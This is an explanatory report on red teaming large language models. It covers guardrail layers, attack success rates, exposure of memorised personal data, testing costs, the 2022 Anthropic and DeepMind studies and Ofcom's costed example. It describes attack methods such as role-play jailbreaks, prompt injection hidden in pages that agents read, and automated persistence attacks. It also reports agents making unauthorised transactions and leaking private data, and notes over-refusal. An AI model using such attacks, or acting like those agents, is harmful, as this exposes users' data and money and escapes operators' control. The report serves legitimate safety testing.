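# Red teaming of large language models: what it costs, what data it can expose, and how guardrails change the results

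## What red teaming a language model involves

Red teaming is an authorised attack on a system to find its failures before others do. Red teaming a large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly involves writing inputs that try to make the model do something it should never do, such as give instructions for a weapon, reveal a stranger's home address or make a payment nobody approved. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. The testers report what worked so that the owner can fix the flaws. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the practice as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the system's developers.

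The name comes from war games. In the tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, red pieces stood for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there through American Cold War simulations to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems.

### Benchmarks and user reports

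A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that testers put to every model in the same form, which makes the scores comparable. One example in Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. A red team instead writes attacks for the particular system it is testing and changes them in response to the answers, so comparing two exercises, even within one company, doesn't necessarily show which model is safer. User reports come later than either kind of test, after someone has already received a harmful answer.

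The methods also support different conclusions. A poor score on a public benchmark reveals a weakness, but a perfect score proves little about security, because a developer can patch a model against the exact prompts. In red teaming, a single failure is enough to show that the failure is possible, according to *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

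In practice, the line between red teaming and benchmarking has blurred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teams used to report mainly descriptions of weaknesses and now increasingly report rates, which people use to rank systems. NVIDIA researchers called the work manual after interviewing practitioners, but that description is now dated, as OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test its models. A team that saves its successful attacks and reruns them on the next model has made a benchmark, though a slightly unfair one, because the prompts were selected for having broken older models.

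### The layers of a chatbot

A commercial chatbot consists of a model and other components built around it, and a red team has to decide which of these to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, separates the protections that developers build into the model from those they add around it at deployment. Both kinds are commonly called guardrails.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which household cleaning products should never be mixed. The question is harmless, and the answer is printed on the bottles.

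The rest of the system is built on a base model, a network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, it may list them, or it may continue with more questions about cleaning, because questions often come in lists. Nobody has yet trained it to refuse, so it would respond in much the same way to someone who said they wanted to poison a person.

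Safety training changes the model itself by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. A well-trained model gives the parent the list and a warning, while a badly tuned one refuses because the wording resembles a request for poison. Refusing a legitimate request because it looks harmful is called over-refusal. Gains from safety training can be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

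System instructions are text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. If a furniture shop has told its assistant to discuss only orders, the model politely declines to answer the parent's question, though it would have answered on another website.

Classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. An input classifier may stop the parent's question before it reaches the main model. An output classifier may cut the answer off at the sentence that names a toxic gas. In both cases, the refusal the parent sees comes from the classifier, not the main model. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a method for scoring resistance to attack, recommends that filters check the whole conversation, because a harmful purpose can be spread over many innocent-looking messages. It also warns against relying on filters alone, since indirect phrasing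 often gets past them.

Monitors check for signs of trouble while the system runs or afterwards. Some track the model's internal signals as it generates an answer, which in many cases makes them harder to bypass than a text filter, though they need careful calibration. Others track each account's activity over time. A parent who asks about one chemical gets an answer, and the system logs the exchange. If the same account then asks about forty more chemicals, staff may review the account and close it.

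The tools and data connected to the model also affect what it can say and do. With web search, it can quote the manufacturer's safety sheet. With the parent's shopping history, it can name the two bottles already in the cupboard, which improves the answer but also puts private data within an attacker's reach. A model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example to reorder the bleach, is called an agent.

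The same model can answer a question through a developer's programming interface and refuse it in a shop's chat window. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore include the system instructions and settings in their formal description of the system under test. A result applies to the configuration tested, so a report that omits the configuration is hard to use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports jailbreak tests run without the classifiers that protect the model in normal use. OpenAI notes that these tests therefore measure only one layer of protection. A test run with some guardrails switched off, called a reduced-safeguard test, shows the most the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

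The system card also has a rare like-for-like comparison of a single layer. OpenAI put its models to work in simulated offices, with email, browsers and sales software, and made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing on purpose. It ran the tests with and without a written policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the version with the policy. The figures are the share of runs that ended badly:

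| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Adding a page of instructions, without retraining, cut the older model's failures by more than half. The newer model had much less room to improve, and it showed no improvement on leaks of private data. A guardrail's benefit depends on the model it is applied to, which is a good reason to distrust any general claim that a filter or policy "cuts risk by half".

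Proper red teaming also covers the non-AI software around the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a branch of computer-security red teaming and that its practitioners should attack those ordinary components too. Majumdar and colleagues criticize most current work for testing only the model. This criticism seems fair for chatbots and even more so for agents, where a carelessly granted permission may contribute to a leak as much as anything the model learned.

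### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that succeed under a stated definition of success. A judge, either a person or another model, decides which attacks succeeded.

Suppose a red team sends 1,000 attacks to a safety-trained model with no filter, and the judge counts 40 successes, a rate of 4%. The team then repeats the test with an output filter, which stops 30 of the 40 successful attacks, or 75%. The other 10 get through, so the success rate falls to 1% even though the model hasn't changed. The correct rate is 4% for the model alone and 1% for the product, which includes the filter.

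The 1% success rate applies only to those 1,000 attacks. The people who wrote them hadn't seen the filter, and they would probably write better ones if they had a few days to study it. The rate also doesn't measure how the filter treats harmless requests. A filter that blocked everything would score 0%, but it would also block the parent with the bucket, so a test needs to report the share of legitimate requests the filter turns away. The rate doesn't measure severity either, since the ten successful attacks could have produced rude jokes or usable recipes for a toxin.

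Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. The testing company Gray Swan planted hostile instructions in material that OpenAI's agents would read, and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4% above, which is a rate per attempt. Researchers also disagree about several other measurement choices, including who or what should act as judge.

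### Four kinds of sensitive material

A test can expose or create material that needs protection, and the right precaution depends on where the material comes from.

During training, a model can memorise passages word for word, including personal details and copyrighted writing. A suitable prompt may then extract them without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. The developer can filter such passages from the model's output, but removing them from the model is much harder. The *International AI Safety Report* describes current "unlearning" methods as sometimes fragile and liable to damage other abilities.

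Connecting an application to a customer database or mailbox can expose private data that the model may never have trained on. An attacker may get at this data by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The operator can fix this by removing access to the data, a remedy that does not exist for memorised text.

A successful red-team test can produce dangerous or illegal content. For example, a red team that gets a model to produce a weapon design then has that design on its disk. In some cases, the law forbids even the attempt. Ofcom points out that making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United Kingdom, so a company cannot test for it directly without risking prosecution.

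The testers' own records are a risk that is easy to overlook, because attackers can use any jailbreak in them that the developer hasn't fixed. NVIDIA recommends that testers tell the model's owner before anyone else and allow time for a fix, as computer-security researchers do. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, in part because the full version could help attackers. It also withheld the names of the programs in a test with 22 software targets, because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown.

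One transcript can fall under several of these headings. If a jailbreak gets a model to reveal a real person's address, the saved conversation contains both the address and the method for getting it.

### What testing costs, and who does it

According to Ofcom, no company had published the full cost of a red-teaming exercise as of 2024, though several had disclosed parts of it. The largest cost is usually staff to plan the work, write attacks, read the answers and handle legal questions. Meta used 350 testers on its Llama 2 model, about 20 of whom were on its internal team.

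Experts cost more per hour than general testers and are harder to replace, because a general tester can't tell a working recipe from a plausible fake. OpenAI invited 50 specialists to attack GPT-4 before its release in 2023, for 10 to 40 hours each, reportedly at about $100 an hour. That implies total fees of $50,000 to $200,000, not counting staff time.

Computing costs come from running the attacks and, in automated red teaming, from generating them and judging the answers. Ofcom expected these costs to be minor for most online services, which is plausible for a few thousand short prompts. Using agents can raise these costs. In one 2026 test, OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra, with up to 64 helper agents, search a web browser for flaws, and the first working attack took 29 hours. Guardrails also add an ongoing cost because filters need extra computing whenever people use the product.

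Specialist material includes research on the harm being tested and reference answers that let a judge recognise a dangerous reply. For some subjects this material is secret or illegal to hold, so a red team cannot obtain it with money alone.

Red teaming can also harm the testers psychologically. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares them with content moderators, who review disturbing material that others have made, whereas a red teamer has to play the abuser and get the model to produce it. The paper collects reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. These reports come from interviews and press accounts, so they show that the harm occurs but not how often, and crowdworkers in one Anthropic study felt positive about the work. Employers still have to budget for support and for time away from the worst content.

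Developers do most of the testing, on their own models. They have the access and knowledge to do it, but they also have a launch date to meet, and experts told Ofcom that some firms skip the repairs because they are eager to release. Companies that build products on another developer's model often test again, which is sensible because the layers added around a model can change the results considerably. Both kinds of company hire contractors, from crowdworkers to specialist firms. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers a bounty for each flaw they found in its AI features. Academics, campaign groups and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) also run independent tests, though some developers' terms forbid outside testing.

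The choice of testers affects which failures are found. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts and concluded that their ideas of risk tended to leave out who the user is and the setting of the conversation. Most such collections are in English. The testing firm ActiveFence partly addressed this by having native speakers write or translate attacks in seven languages, including Bengali and Thai. Members of the public can add more variety, and thousands could in principle take part at little cost per person. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for public red teaming, found broad support for the idea but few attempts to carry it out.

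## Anthropic's crowdworker study and the first automated red teaming, 2022

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each published a large red-teaming study. Anthropic hired people to write the attacks, while DeepMind used one language model to attack another. The models they tested are long obsolete, but red teams still use both methods, and researchers still work with the attacks Anthropic collected.

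### The crowdworkers' task

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Seventeen of the workers came from Upwork, a site for freelancers, and the rest came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

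Each worker wrote a short note on the planned attack, then chatted with the assistant and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions suggested some topics, asked for one topic per attack and discouraged obvious profanity, but otherwise let workers choose what to try. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. The second reply gave the worker another chance to get a bad answer, and the worker's choice gave Anthropic a labelled pair to train on. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers didn't know which of Anthropic's models they were attacking.

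Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork freelancers got at least $20 an hour. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 in total, or roughly $1.50 per attack. Engineering time and the cost of training and running the models raised the total at least tenfold, so about $15 per attack is a better estimate of the data's cost.

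Paying workers by the piece rewarded speed. Some wrote a template asking for an insult that began with a given letter, then resubmitted it with a different letter or target. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The collection is therefore less varied than its size suggests.

### Whether an attack had worked

Workers reported success in about 35% of their attacks. To check those ratings, Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the worker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised the figure to 0.49, and leaving out the worker who wrote the attack raised it to 0.55, but people who had read the same conversation still often disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded.

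For some attacks, agreement wouldn't have settled much anyway, because Anthropic didn't know whether its workers had the expertise to judge, say, bomb-making instructions.

As a second, automatic measure, the study used a preference model, a separate model that scores how harmless a reply is. Anthropic trained it on the workers' choices between replies and recorded the lowest score in each conversation. These lowest scores broadly followed the workers' ratings but varied widely among attacks that workers had rated the same.

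### Four kinds of model

The workers attacked four kinds of model, each in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

The plain model had no guardrail and had seen only one sample conversation, to make it behave like a chat assistant. The prompted model had seen 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third kind used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model wrote 16 replies, the preference model ranked them, and the worker saw only the two least harmful. This works much like an output filter. The fourth kind was trained for safety through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewarded the model for replies that the preference model scored well. Rejection sampling needs little extra training but a lot of computing for every answer. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing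 once, during training, and little for each answer after that.

Prompting made almost no difference in the crowdworker study. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts had found it effective, especially for the largest models. They suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people in a live conversation. If so, the earlier tests made prompting look like a stronger guardrail than it was, since untrained crowdworkers could get past it.

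Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, partly because they tended to dodge questions, and a dodged question doesn't count as a successful attack.

The study's main result was that models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, with the largest matching rejection sampling on the preference model's score. The evidence for this is limited because the trend appeared in that automatic score but not in the workers' own ratings, and the models had been explicitly trained to score well on it. It is fairer to conclude that safety training helped the largest model, but by an uncertain amount. Every version still gave some harmful replies, including the two best protected.

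Attack success also varied by type of harm. Hate speech and discrimination were among the most common targets, but attempts to get help with lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded at a higher rate, perhaps because they are subtler. According to a summary memo from Anthropic, workers also judged attacks involving misinformation more successful than those about digital piracy.

### One model attacks another

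Six months earlier, DeepMind had published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The study tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to write the attacks.

First, the researchers gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list, repeating this until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot then answered them all. Finally, a classifier made from a smaller version of Gopher classified 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

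Most of the questions were small talk. When asked which superpower it would choose, the chatbot picked invisibility because it would be useful for spying on people.

The researchers then strengthened the attacker by showing it questions that had already worked, training it further on such questions, and using reinforcement learning to reward it for eliciting offensive replies. For comparison, they tried questions that paid people had written for an earlier study.

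| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Questions that were themselves offensive | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |
| Model, no examples | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Model shown successful questions | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Model trained on successful questions | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, held close to its earlier wording | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
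| Reinforcement learning, freest setting | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |

The attacker with the highest success rate mostly repeated itself, using the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions. It had found one weakness and kept exploiting it, which helps show how serious that weakness is but does almost nothing to find others. The more restrained version of the attacker did slightly better than the paid people and produced almost as much variety as they did.

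The figure of 18,444 counts replies that the classifier flagged, and people did not confirm each one. On a set of conversations labelled by people, the classifier was right 84.5% of the time. When nearly all replies are harmless, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless replies here would produce about 5,000. Perez and colleagues recommend using a flawed classifier only to find candidates, which people or other classifiers then check.

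### The private details that came out

The researchers also searched the chatbot's 500,000 replies for memorised text and found 1,709 that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data. In 821 of these, the shared passage occurred only once in the training data, so a model can memorise text that isn't repeated there. One reply presented a blogger's favourite books as the chatbot's own.

They then generated 100,000 questions for each of several kinds of personal detail:

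| Detail | Replies containing one | Different ones given | Of these, in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| US Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |

Of the 32 Social Security numbers in the training data, 31 appeared to be fake, such as 123-45-6789, and one may have been real. A similar test for home addresses found only one, which was also made up. The phone numbers were more worrying because they included real mobile numbers and about 200 helplines, some of which the chatbot gave out in the wrong context. If a chatbot presents a hospital's number as its own, the hospital may get calls from strangers, even though the number was never secret.

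Usually only a developer can compare a model's replies with its training data. In Anthropic's study, workers made 916 attempts to obtain personal information, and reviewers checked the results by hand. The reviewers found that some of the addresses didn't exist, but they couldn't readily verify Social Security or driving licence numbers. Later studies extracted memorised text from commercial models too.

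### What people and machines missed

DeepMind produced about 13 times as many attacks as Anthropic, with far less human labour. Directing the attacker at a new kind of harm usually took a few minutes of rewording. Reinforcement learning needed a lot of computing, spread over 128 machines with Google's AI chips, but much of the benefit was available with less. An attacker one-fortieth the size of Gopher, with no extra training, got offensive replies to 4.3% of its questions.

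Human and automated red teaming missed different problems. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies from DeepMind's chatbot, 37 didn't occur in the earlier human-written dataset. Paid attackers tended to be rude, so they were less likely to discover that a polite question could also draw an offensive reply. The automated search also made some problems easy to fix. The researchers traced one joke about dyslexia to 546 occurrences in the training data, which DeepMind could delete before training another model.

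Anthropic's crowdworkers never tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the models had been trained on some. They also missed a type of attack that Anthropic's staff found informally, which involved asking the model to play a malevolent character. An automated attacker has a more basic limitation because it learns only from failures that its classifier can detect. A hate speech classifier, for example, won't detect misinformation.

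Single-question tests also miss some failures that emerge in longer conversations. When DeepMind's attacker held dialogues of up to 16 turns, the chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the dialogue went on, and one offensive reply made another more likely. Yet 19 of the 22 specialists whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed focused on single-turn attacks.

### The effect on testers

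Ganguli and colleagues worried that the work would harm workers, so they interviewed professionals who had managed moderation of disturbing material at technology companies. On their advice, Anthropic warned workers clearly about the content, let them choose their own topics, and encouraged them to take breaks and mix in other tasks. Reviewers, who had to read others' attacks, could also preview and skip conversations, and they shared a chat channel with the research staff. Anthropic paid reviewers by the hour because quotas add stress.

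The published survey results are positive, but they come from 49 responses by 15 people, all of them reviewers from the small group with the best support. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive. Answering was optional, and anyone who disliked the work could leave. We can infer very little from these figures about the 307 Mechanical Turk workers, whom Anthropic paid by the piece.

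Writing attacks may be harder on people than reading them. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which volunteers who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text. A short laboratory session is very different from months of employment, but the experiment suggests that people can be distressed by attacking a machine. Confidentiality rules can add to the distress, since testers may be unable to talk about what they have seen. Pendse and colleagues propose borrowing protective practices from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators.

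Employers appear to have been slow to respond to testers' distress. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teams, found that most companies offered no formal psychological support, so testers relied on each other or kept quiet. One tester said they had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Some men who voiced discomfort moved to other work or left, and one interviewee described managers replacing male testers with women. However common this is, moving the distress to other employees does not remedy it.

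The problem is worse when testers belong to the targeted group. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans to draw out stereotypes about people who, like them, had attended universities outside Seoul, a background that can count against a person in hiring and marriage. Participants received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes. They used their experience of discrimination to devise effective attacks that outsiders might not have thought of. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a stronger sense of agency from protecting others.

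Before the study, the researchers screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, excluded seven and gave them information about counselling. This was a sensible precaution that an employer could copy, but it means the results probably understate the harm to unscreened workers.

### Publishing the attacks

Anthropic released its attack data in August 2022. Ganguli and colleagues gave arguments for and against the release. In its favor, other researchers could use the data to build classifiers, study which attacks work and develop automated methods, and few could afford to collect as much themselves. An earlier, smaller release had proved useful. The team also wanted to make sharing more common, since most companies have good commercial reasons to keep embarrassing results private.

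But anyone could use the same data to train a deliberately harmful model. In June 2022, an independent researcher had already trained a model on hateful posts from the web forum 4chan and deployed it. The attacks might also expose weaknesses in products already in use, distress readers or reveal personal details. The team also acknowledged that critics could pick out the worst replies to embarrass Anthropic.

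Anthropic removed every conversation that an automatic search flagged for personal details, even when the details were probably invented. It also kept its harmlessness classifier private. The team consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, most of whom favoured release, but still felt it had made the decision "in a vacuum".

Publishing this material looks like the right choice because much of it consists of insults and requests for bad advice, which give a criminal little help. That reasoning wouldn't justify publishing working jailbreaks for a current model that can find software flaws. In 2026, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues still listed Anthropic's collection among four major red-teaming datasets.

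### Automated attackers since 2022

A public collection of attacks becomes less useful as developers train models against it, which is one reason to build automated attackers that can generate new attacks. These attackers have improved, but the problems seen in DeepMind's study have persisted.

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) used attackers that held conversations over several rounds. These attackers tended to abandon topics where they rarely succeeded for easier ones. This raises the overall success rate but leaves the hardest topics, possibly including the most dangerous, least tested.

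The choice of judge also affects the results. In a comparison from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), people without special training drew out no replies that the automatic judge rated more than 50% likely to be toxic, while the automated attacker drew out many. But one of the attacker's listed successes was a polite reply explaining that cats can't be friends with people, which the judge rated 98.7% likely to be toxic, so at least some of the attacker's advantage came from the judge's mistakes.

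By 2026, a small attack model could be very good at goals it had been trained on. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, started with Qwen3-8B, a freely available, safety-trained model with about 8 billion parameters. For each goal, such as getting the target to produce malicious software, a larger model wrote examples, possible disguises and a marking scheme. The small model then wrote attacks and received a reward whenever a judge using the marking scheme decided that one had worked. Its average success rate on the training goals rose from 33.89% to 85%.

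The trained model improved much less on goals it hadn't seen before. The untrained model succeeded on these 20.87% of the time, the version that had done best on the practised goals reached 29.35%, and another trained version reached 37.8%. The drop from 85% on the practised goals doesn't cleanly measure how much skill carried over, because fixed pattern-matching programs, not a language model, judged the new goals. On some of these, every attacker scored zero because the larger model had changed the goal so much that the attacks no longer matched the program's pattern.

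Successful attacks from the untrained model were, on average, slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. Adding a reward for variety sometimes helped, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

These results come from a small attacker aimed at small open models, so they shouldn't be taken as an upper limit. Large developers, such as OpenAI with its GPT-Red, have more computing power and full access to their own systems. People are still needed even when attacks are cheap to write. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human judges, but telling whether an answer is actually harmful takes a specialist, especially for the new goals.

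## Ofcom's worked example: planning, staffing and paying for a first exercise

Most companies that add a chatbot to an app or website lack the research budgets that Anthropic and DeepMind had for their 2022 studies, and lack staff who already understand language models. Ofcom's 2024 discussion paper describes a fictional exercise for such a company and estimates the working days it would take. The example breaks down the labour in more detail than any of the real exercises Ofcom found.

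The company in Ofcom's example is a large social media service whose users are mostly children. It wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and it needs to know whether the chatbot would give children content that promotes eating disorders. Britain's Online Safety Act puts such content in its top category of material harmful to children, alongside pornography and content about suicide and self-harm.

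### The four stages

The service first picks a team from its own staff and brings in an outside specialist in child safety and eating disorders. Together they define the harm and collect examples of content that does and doesn't fit the definition. This is difficult because a recovery story and a post praising starvation can share much of their wording. They also look at eating-disorder content that has already appeared on the platform and ask the model's developer what earlier tests found.

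The team then invents users. One is a child who asks about exercise, food or celebrities and comes across harmful content by accident. Another already has an eating disorder and uses code words to look for it. The accidental case is worth testing because a model can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. Google's AI search summaries, for example, once included the claim that eating rocks can be healthy.

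In the second stage, the team writes attacks by hand and uses a language model to produce variations, for a total of 10,000 prompts to send to the chatbot.

The team then uses text and image classifiers to identify which responses contain eating-disorder content. It calculates an attack success rate for the whole exercise and for each type of content and attack. In Ofcom's story, the chatbot is worse at withholding distressing images than text, and asking it to play a role is an especially effective attack.

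Classifiers save a lot of reading. At one minute per response, a person would need about 167 hours to check all 10,000. One interviewee told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing, so the job would bring eight people to that point. But classifiers are unreliable on subtle material. One developer's classifier mistook belly buttons for sexual content, and in a separate Ofcom study a popular tool misjudged 87% of the hate speech in a test set. A classifier for eating disorders could easily flag good recovery advice and pass a diet plan that would endanger an underweight child, so the specialist should check a sample of both flagged and unflagged responses.

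In the last stage, the team takes its findings to senior managers. The service adds input filters, aimed mainly at role-play prompts, and stronger output filters for images. It sends a report to the model's developer and to groups that support people with eating disorders. It doesn't launch the chatbot until the filters are working.

Real companies are less thorough. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a flaw that appears only after a long conversation, such as one with more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users rarely talk to a chatbot for that long. Repairs can also fail. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found in 2023 that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were producing as many false narratives as five months earlier, although OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their safeguards in between.

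The fictional team doesn't repeat its attacks once the filters are in place, or measure how many harmless requests the filters block. On a children's service, a filter against role play could block a lot of innocent play.

### The cost of 143 person-days

Ofcom assumes a team of 12, made up of one AI specialist, one specialist in the harm being tested and ten "technologists" (technical staff). It gives their time in days but doesn't estimate the cost. The last column below assumes $800 per person-day, based on eight hours at the $100 an hour OpenAI reportedly paid its outside experts on GPT-4.

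| Task | AI specialist | Harm specialist | Technologists | Total days | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | $8,000 |
| Set objectives | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | $9,600 |
| Develop scenarios | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | $16,800 |
| Run the attacks | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55 | $44,000 |
| Analyse the results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | $24,000 |
| Write the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | $12,000 |
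| Total | 38 | 33 | 72 | 143 | $114,400 |

Planning takes 43 days, running the attacks 55, and analysis and reporting 45. The total cost falls to $85,600 if technologists cost $400 a day and the two specialists still cost $800.

Attacking the chatbot therefore accounts for less than 40% of the work. If the tasks are done one after another, the exercise takes 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks, and nine of the ten technologists work on it for only one of those weeks.

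The harm specialist is not scheduled to work during the week of attacks. This looks like a false economy, because a technologist may not notice an answer that an eating-disorder specialist would want to pursue. Adding the specialist for that week would cost another $4,000.

### What the estimate leaves out

Ofcom excludes computing costs because it expects most services to have spare capacity or be able to add it cheaply. It says that running the chatbot, the prompt generator and the classifiers needs at least four A100s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre chip. A small company without such chips would have to rent them. Ofcom also warns that costs can rise tenfold or more if a model needs several computers. It suggests that paying for access through a developer's interface may be cheaper than hosting the model.

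The estimate also excludes the cost of repairs, which depends on what the test finds. Adding a keyword filter may take an afternoon, while retraining a model can cost far more than the test.

The example also leaves out a second test, although Ofcom advises testing both before and after adding safety measures. Repeating the attacks, analysis and report at the original staffing would take 100 person-days, or $80,000 at the rate above. That estimate is probably too high, because the team would already have its prompts and classifiers. But a company that budgets for only one round won't find out whether its repairs worked.

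Ofcom expects later exercises to cost less as the service gains experience, for instance when it tests the same chatbot for another kind of harm. Most of the saving would probably come from planning, since the team can reuse its tools and some of its invented users. The team would still need a new specialist and a new definition of the harm.

### What real exercises have cost

The best figures for a real exercise are still those for GPT-4. Outside experts' fees totalled $50,000 to $200,000 for 500 to 2,000 hours of work (roughly 63 to 250 eight-hour days) over the six months before release. The cost and hours of Ofcom's fictional exercise fall within these ranges, but they cover everyone's time from the first meeting to the final report.

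Other companies have disclosed less. Meta didn't say how many hours its 350 Llama 2 testers worked, but one day each would come to more than twice Ofcom's total. Google doesn't say how many people take part in its exercises, but Ofcom learned that they typically last six weeks to three months, so Ofcom's eight weeks is realistic.

Some companies, such as Snap, pay bounties for successful attacks instead. Snap worked with the security firm HackerOne and gave the hackers about a hundred descriptions of images that its rules prohibited as a starting point. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity and persistence. A bounty limits what a company spends on failed attacks, but the company can't calculate a success rate unless someone records those failures too.

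Microsoft reported paying over $20 million through its bug bounty programmes for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, or about $7,900 per report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The largest single reward was $200,000. These figures cover flaws in all kinds of Microsoft software, so they are only a rough guide to the price of an AI flaw.

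### Human and automated attackers

The largest item in Ofcom's estimate, ten technologists attacking the chatbot for five days, is also the obvious one to automate. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret it had been told to protect.

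Users who automated at least part of their attack eventually solved a challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Full automation did best, at 76.9%, while a mixture of the two methods reached 63.1%. When manual attackers succeeded, though, they were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. (The paper describes this as 5.2 times faster, but its medians give a ratio closer to 7.7.)

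Much of automation's advantage may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions, and only about 2% of all attempts succeeded. In one automated session, a chatbot connected to a database revealed its secret on the 614th try, long after most people would have stopped. A person got a secret out of another chatbot in 12 tries with a playful request.

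The times are even harder to compare. Mulla and colleagues point out that people solve easy challenges by hand in a minute or two and write programs only for the hard ones, which makes manual work look fast. The recorded times also start at the first attempt, so they leave out any time spent writing the program beforehand.

Automation would save a company like Ofcom's fictional service less than one might expect from these results. Even if it replaced all 50 days of the technologists' attacks, 93 person-days would remain. Crucible could also confirm a success automatically, by checking whether the attacker had the secret, but deciding whether an answer encourages a child to starve takes judgement, so the harm specialist's 33 days would be the last to cut.

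### Shorter tests and higher bills in 2026

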